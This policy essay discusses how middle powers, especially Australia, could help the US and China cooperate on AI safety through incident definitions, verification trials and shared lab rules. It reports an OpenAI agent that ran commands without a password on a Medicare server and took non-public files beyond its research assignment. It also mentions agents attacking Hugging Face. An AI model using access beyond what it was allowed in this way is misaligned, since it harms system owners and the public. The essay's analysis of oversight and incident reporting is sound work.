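The case against brokers is strong. Pakistan was useful in 1971 because Nixon could not simply telephone Beijing. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. They had confirmed the last two in September, according to CNA's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate between summits. Neither president has publicly asked for help, and Trump has dismissed global rules outright. The six leaders who offered to monitor nuclear tests in the 1980s failed even though one of the two powers welcomed them.

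This leaves little need for third countries to carry messages or host talks. The case for their help with technical work is stronger, because the presidents cannot do that work themselves and their officials have barely started it, at least in public.

| Job | Who does it now | What a third country could add |
|---|---|---|
| Carry messages | The presidents, Bessent and He | A second route if Beijing refuses an American call |
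| Host talks | The two governments and summit hosts | A quiet venue for engineers |
| Draft text | No shared draft is public | A definition of an AI incident and a standard warning form |
| Compare tests | Each country's institutes, separately | The same tests on American and Chinese models |
| Verify | Nobody, since there is no limit to check | Inspectors, and computers that both sides trust |

Drafting is the most promising of these roles. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". According to four attendees cited in the same article, the Chinese at the 2024 Geneva session dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. A draft from a third country would give Beijing one less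 reason to reject the text before reading it, though it would not remove the suspicion.

Much would depend on who drafted the text. China refused to endorse the 2024 text on military AI from a summit in South Korea, a US ally. Australia and Canada share intelligence with Washington, so China might also reject a draft from either alone. Singapore could invite a few American and Chinese engineers to agree on what counts as an incident and design a one-page warning form. Officials could then adopt the definition and the form without saying where they came from.

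Comparing tests would be harder. A third country's institute can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. American frontier models are closed, and in June 2026 Washington cut off even its closest allies from two of Anthropic's models. Chinese developers are also starting to withhold their strongest weights. An institute in Singapore or London could therefore compare last year's models fairly easily, but it would need permission from both sides to compare the strongest current ones.

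Verification would come last, because there would be little point in building a site for it before Washington and Beijing had agreed on something to check. If they did agree on a limit, a third country could host the trusted computers that inspectors would need, provided both governments believed it would not leak what it learned, but no country has yet earned that trust on AI.

### Could a bloc of middle powers force the issue?

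Some proposals would have third countries apply pressure rather than offer help. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues suggest that middle powers agree on a ban among themselves and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join. Carney's argument is milder, but it also starts from what such countries can withhold or supply.

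Minerals are the weakest part of this case. The Straits Times reports that Canada and Australia together produce 34 per cent of the world's lithium, 32 per cent of its uranium and 41 per cent of its iron ore, but none of these materials is particular to AI chips. An iron ore embargo would hurt Chinese steelmakers and Australian miners long before it affected an AI laboratory. China also dominates the processing of critical minerals, so it could retaliate.

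Chip-making equipment matters far more, because only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the Netherlands has never let ASML sell those machines to China, so extending that ban to other countries would hurt the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that supply American developers, and China would gain. Those factories could also keep running for years on the machines they already own, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the American parts that ASML depends on.

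Market access is the most practical form of pressure. Spielkamp argues that the European Union could already restrain the leading developers by enforcing its existing laws with fines in the billions. The countries that signed the September appeal could go further and refuse to let companies sell a frontier model until independent evaluators had tested it and the developer had agreed to report serious incidents. That rule would apply equally to American and Chinese companies, and governments could adopt it without either president's consent.

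A condition on sales would not cover every model. OpenAI's July agents, for example, ran mainly on a model that the company never meant to release. Customs officers also cannot stop people from downloading open-weight models. Market rules could spread testing and incident reporting, but they would do little to slow development inside a laboratory.

The bloc would also have to stay united under pressure. Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026) notes that Europe still relies on American security guarantees and that countries everywhere depend on trade with China. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says Washington has chosen to pressure its allies to comply rather than offer them incentives, and warns that this may drive more countries towards China's cheaper, more open models. Governments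 in that position may sign an appeal but hesitate to block American products. The Paris declaration asked for more specific commitments than the September appeal, and far fewer governments signed it at first.

Even successful pressure can produce a fragile deal. Kyle Beardsley's 2008 study of international crises, *Agreement without Peace?*, found that mediation made a formal agreement more likely, but the peace tended to be less durable in the long run, especially when the mediator used leverage. Once the outside pressure fades, the parties may no longer want the deal.

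Britain will have a gentler way to influence Washington and Beijing in 2027, when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Both countries are members, and the president can choose what officials work on for a year. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting he would put AI at the forefront of the group's discussions and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

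## What could Australia do?

Australia could help most by drafting a definition of an AI incident that the US and China could both use. An AI agent has already broken into an Australian government website, the government is preparing a law that needs such a definition, and Australian diplomats have helped to finish difficult international texts before. Australia has much less chance of persuading the US and Chinese presidents to slow AI development. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has proposed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a template, but it is better suited to controlling the spread of dangerous AI models than the speed of development.

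### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it turned to a website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

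The break-in was minor, but the news took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the break-in in its own records | Up to 54 days, to 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 more days, to 10 September |
| The agency's security staff see the email | About a day and a half |
| They confirm the weakness and take the site offline | Four more days, to 15 September |
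| The responsible minister's team tells the prime minister's office | Four more days, to 19 September |

OpenAI accounts for about 83 of the 92 days, but the government's nine days would also be far too long in a crisis. The company had written to an inbox for public tip-offs. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, when a ministerial adviser suggested doing so because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief also wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so a victim may want secrecy as much as the developer does.

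Contact between leaders did not alert Australia to the breach. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said Altman had not known about the breach.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. He said OpenAI had delayed warning people because it wanted more facts first, and had learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have found the breach by itself.

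The week before the hearing, OpenAI reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* attributes the improvement to live monitoring of models in training, which now triggers an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. A reporting deadline would therefore do little by itself, because a company has to detect a hack before it can report it.

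### The law and the diplomacy

The Australian government was planning compulsory AI rules before the public heard about the breach. On 15 July, it set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to design and legislate national standards. That day, Albanese signalled that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. Until then, the government had relied on voluntary standards, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. By 18 September, the proposed rules would require AI companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

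On 10 November the government announced duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents "rapidly", publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator could impose large penalties.

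The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The government plans to legislate in 2027 but has not yet said which models the law would cover or how many hours "rapidly" means.

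Albanese had raised the subject abroad in September. Johnson (2026), in *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race*, quotes him as calling the United States and China "the big two giants" and saying "we want to see cooperation". Information Age reported that he also wanted the two countries to agree on a global pact like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with rules to keep humans in control. He was campaigning for a seat on the UN Security Council at the time, which gave him another reason to propose global rules.

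Albanese told the General Assembly that the agent's access to the Medicare site was unacceptable, according to ABC Color's *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA tras la infiltración* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Albanese warns Indo-Pacific not 'chessboard' for powers* reports that he said in another New York speech that the Indo-Pacific was not a "chessboard" for the great powers and that its countries were "writing their own script". He seems to want a say in the rules more than a role as go-between for the US and China.

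Foreign Minister Penny Wong gave the fullest statement of the policy in a speech to the Senate on 24 November. She said Australia would work with partners so that the race to develop frontier AI did not reward "speed over prudence" (Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power*, 2026). That meant building trust between countries and "cooperating when things go wrong". She said Australia had helped shape the international order in non-proliferation and online safety, and "with artificial intelligence, we intend to do it again" (Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*). The government has stated these aims but has not published terms for a treaty.

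### Writing an AI Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between a few countries that have nuclear weapons and the many that do not. An AI treaty might strike a similar bargain.

| Part of the bargain | Nuclear treaty | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the technology | The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 | The United States and China |
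| What they promise not to do | Hand over nuclear weapons, or help others to make them | Export or publish the weights of the most dangerous models |
| What the others give up | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Training models above an agreed limit |
| What the others get | Peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of disarmament talks | Safe frontier models and defensive tools, and a promise of talks on pacing |
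| Who checks | International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, mainly in countries without the weapons | Inspectors at data centres outside the United States and China |
| How to leave | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The promise not to hand over weapons applies best to AI, because the leading American developers already keep their model weights private and China has drafted export licences for its strongest models.

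An AI treaty that copied the nuclear treaty exactly would put inspections in the wrong places. The nuclear treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors but lets the five nuclear powers choose whether to, because its purpose is to stop more countries from getting the weapons. The most dangerous AI work takes place in the US and China, which an exact copy would exempt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare site came from an American company.

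The treaty also does very little to slow the countries that already have nuclear weapons. It commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, but sets no deadline. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986. This promise is the weakest part of the treaty, and a pacing agreement needs its equivalent to be the strongest.

Other countries would also have good reason to refuse. France, Canada and South Korea would have to accept a permanent limit on their own AI developers. India has never joined the nuclear treaty, which it calls discriminatory, and could make the same complaint about AI. The promise of access would be hard to believe after Washington cut off its closest allies from Anthropic's Mythos in June. Australia would give up little, because it has no frontier laboratory. It gave up more when it joined the nuclear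 treaty, since some of its leaders had wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

Still, the treaty has done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Only nine do today, though American security guarantees also helped. Fewer frontier developers would make a later pacing agreement easier to negotiate and check. Albanese's idea would therefore work better as a second step, after the United States and China had agreed to limits on themselves, which the nuclear treaty never required. Other countries would then join a wider agreement against spreading the models.

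### What Australian diplomats have achieved

Wong's claim about Australia's record is fair. Australia mostly succeeded when the great powers wanted a result, or at least would not block one, but lacked a text or a procedure.

The **Chemical Weapons Convention** is the best example. Negotiators in Geneva had worked on a draft for more than a decade, but many points were still in dispute. In March 1992 Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister, presented a complete text with a compromise for each dispute. The Australian text helped the chairman prepare his own draft, and the negotiators finished that September. Australia had also invited chemical companies and governments to a conference in Canberra in 1989, because the treaty would require inspections of private plants. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most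 of their stocks.

In **Cambodia**, the warring factions could not agree on who should govern until an election. In November 1989 Evans proposed that the United Nations do much of the governing, developing an idea from the US congressman Stephen Solarz. An Australian official took the plan to 13 countries in a few weeks, and others in Canberra worked out the staff and money it would need. The Security Council's five permanent members then took over the negotiations, and the parties signed a settlement in Paris in October 1991. The timing was good because Vietnam had withdrawn its troops and China and the Soviet Union had repaired their relations.

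Australia helped get the **nuclear test ban** treaty adopted by taking it to a different forum. In August 1996 India blocked the finished treaty in Geneva, where every member had a veto. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The United States and China signed the treaty but never ratified it, and it is still not in force.

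Australia set up the **Australia Group** without needing the great powers to agree with each other. UN investigators had found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and Iraq had bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. Australia invited exporting countries to align their export controls. Fifteen of them and the European Commission first met in 1985, and 42 countries and the European Union now take part. The group has no treaty and decides by consensus, and China and Russia are not members.

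The **Canberra Commission** had the least effect on policy. In 1995 Australia recruited 17 people to plan the elimination of nuclear weapons. They included a former US defence secretary, a general who had commanded American nuclear forces and a retired Chinese ambassador. The government that appointed them lost an election before they finished. Their 1996 report proposed practical first steps, such as taking missiles off alert, but no nuclear power adopted the programme.

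Some of these conditions hold now. Both presidents want an incident channel, but no public text says how it will work, so there is room for someone to draft the terms. The leading companies are also willing to cooperate, at least on reporting. Other conditions are missing. Neither president has asked for a pacing agreement, so there are no competing positions for a compromise text to reconcile. Relations between the great powers are also fragile, whereas they were improving when Evans did his best work. The General Assembly could again bypass a single objector, but its vote cannot make Trump and Xi sign anything.

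### Access to both capitals

Australia has working relations with both governments. Imran Khalid writes that China accounts for about a third of Australia's trade and has removed restrictions that once affected more than $20 billion of Australian exports. The two countries also hold a regular High Level Dialogue, and the foreign minister's media releases for September 2025 include the ninth round. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Medicare breach in December in a speech about the dangers of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

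Australia can also disagree with the United States without losing the alliance. It refused to join the American war on Iran but kept its place in AUKUS, its pact with the United States and Britain for nuclear-powered submarines, according to HeadTopics' *Australia Refuses to Join US War on Iran, Keeps AUKUS and Revives*. The same report says the Quad, which links Australia, India, Japan and the United States, has announced its first joint military operation, a maritime surveillance programme.

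Beijing objects to both groupings, and AUKUS includes joint work on military AI. Chinese officials would reasonably assume that anything they told Australian experts might reach American intelligence. In 2025, Australia also turned down a Chinese offer to cooperate on AI, citing sovereignty and technology security. A narrow discussion of accidents would carry fewer risks than the cooperation Australia refused, but it would have to explain the difference.

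Australia's lack of a frontier laboratory limits its technical work more than its diplomacy. It cannot offer to slow down or demonstrate inspections on its own frontier developers. It has no leading AI company of its own to protect, but it still has a commercial interest because it wants OpenAI and Anthropic to buy computing power from large new data centres in Australia.

Because of its ties to the United States, Australia would do best as a joint broker with a country that Beijing trusts more, such as Singapore. Australia could show a draft to Washington while its partner showed the same draft to Chinese officials.

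### Four roles

#### Defining a reportable incident

Australia has to define "incident" for its own law anyway, and the definition should cover events like the Medicare breach. It could include any case in which an AI agent enters a computer system outside its assignment without the owner's permission. A definition based on serious physical or economic harm would miss the Medicare breach, which Australian officials rated "low" in impact.

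The reporting deadline should run from when a developer first suspects a break-in, because OpenAI took about a month to establish the facts. With a 24-hour deadline, Australia would have received its notice by 13 August instead of 10 September. The warning should also go to an office staffed at all hours. Companies will want some protection for what they disclose. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has recommended that regulators not use compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently.

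Australia's parliament would have to pass the domestic version of the definition. Bessent's and He Lifeng's officials would have to accept the same wording for the international version, so Australia should circulate a short draft well before its law is ready. The clearest success would be an American or Chinese warning that used the definition, even if nobody credited Australia.

#### Technical work on verification

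Scientists from Australia and many other countries spent about two decades testing how to exchange earthquake data before governments finished negotiating the nuclear test-ban treaty. Australia now hosts about 20 of the treaty's monitoring stations, and one of its government offices handles nuclear, chemical and test-ban verification. Australia therefore has people who know how inspections work, though few of them know how to inspect a data centre.

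Australia could host a trial of ways to detect hidden AI training runs. One team would try to hide a training run among ordinary work, and a team of inspectors would look for it in power readings and computing records. The site's owner, its tenant and the US government, which controls exports of the chips, would all have to agree. The US government would probably refuse to let Chinese engineers near the newest chips, so the trial should use older ones. The trial would succeed if American and Chinese experts both accepted the published results, including the number of runs the inspectors missed.

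Money and computing power are the main obstacles. The country's AI Safety Institute began work only in 2026. The parliamentary committee wants the government to consider requiring large AI projects to set aside some of their computing power for public-interest work, which could include such a trial. But the Australian Academy of Science warns in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that this would not be enough to meet the country's growing needs.

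#### Hosting expert talks

Australia has a weaker claim to this role than Singapore. It brought senior Americans and a Chinese diplomat together in the Canberra Commission, but Singapore has already done the same on AI and is a shorter flight from China. Australia could pay for a joint series of meetings in Singapore and send its own specialists.

Both governments would have to let their engineers attend, and Beijing would need an assurance that the other participants were not there to collect intelligence. If the meetings took place in Australia, its security agencies would also have to let Chinese AI experts into the country. The same engineers returning for a second meeting, and officials adopting something the engineers had written, would be better signs of progress than a communiqué.

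#### Common conditions for laboratories

Governments could require every laboratory operating in their countries to run the same tests and file the same incident reports. The Australian plan applies to companies, not only to the products they sell, so it could cover unreleased models like the one that entered the Medicare site.

Australia is a small market, but it has some bargaining power while OpenAI and Anthropic wait for approval of the data centres they plan to use. It could attach conditions to that approval, as it does to uranium exports, which it sells only to countries that accept safeguards against their use in weapons. The companies could build elsewhere, though, so the conditions would work better if several governments adopted them together.

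Britain is the obvious partner. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the British AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. Australia could adopt British tests instead of developing its own, and offer its reporting rules in return.

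The Australian committee also suggests that a laboratory training its models overseas could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. Countries would then not each have to send their own evaluators to San Francisco, but this would work for Chinese developers only if the network found a Chinese institute it trusted.

The Australian parliament and at least two or three other governments would have to adopt matching rules. The US government would not need to sign, but it could threaten tariffs if it thought the rules singled out American companies, so Chinese developers that operate in Australia should face the same duties. The arrangement would be working once regulators in several countries accepted the same incident report and both an American and a Chinese developer had let outsiders test a model before release.
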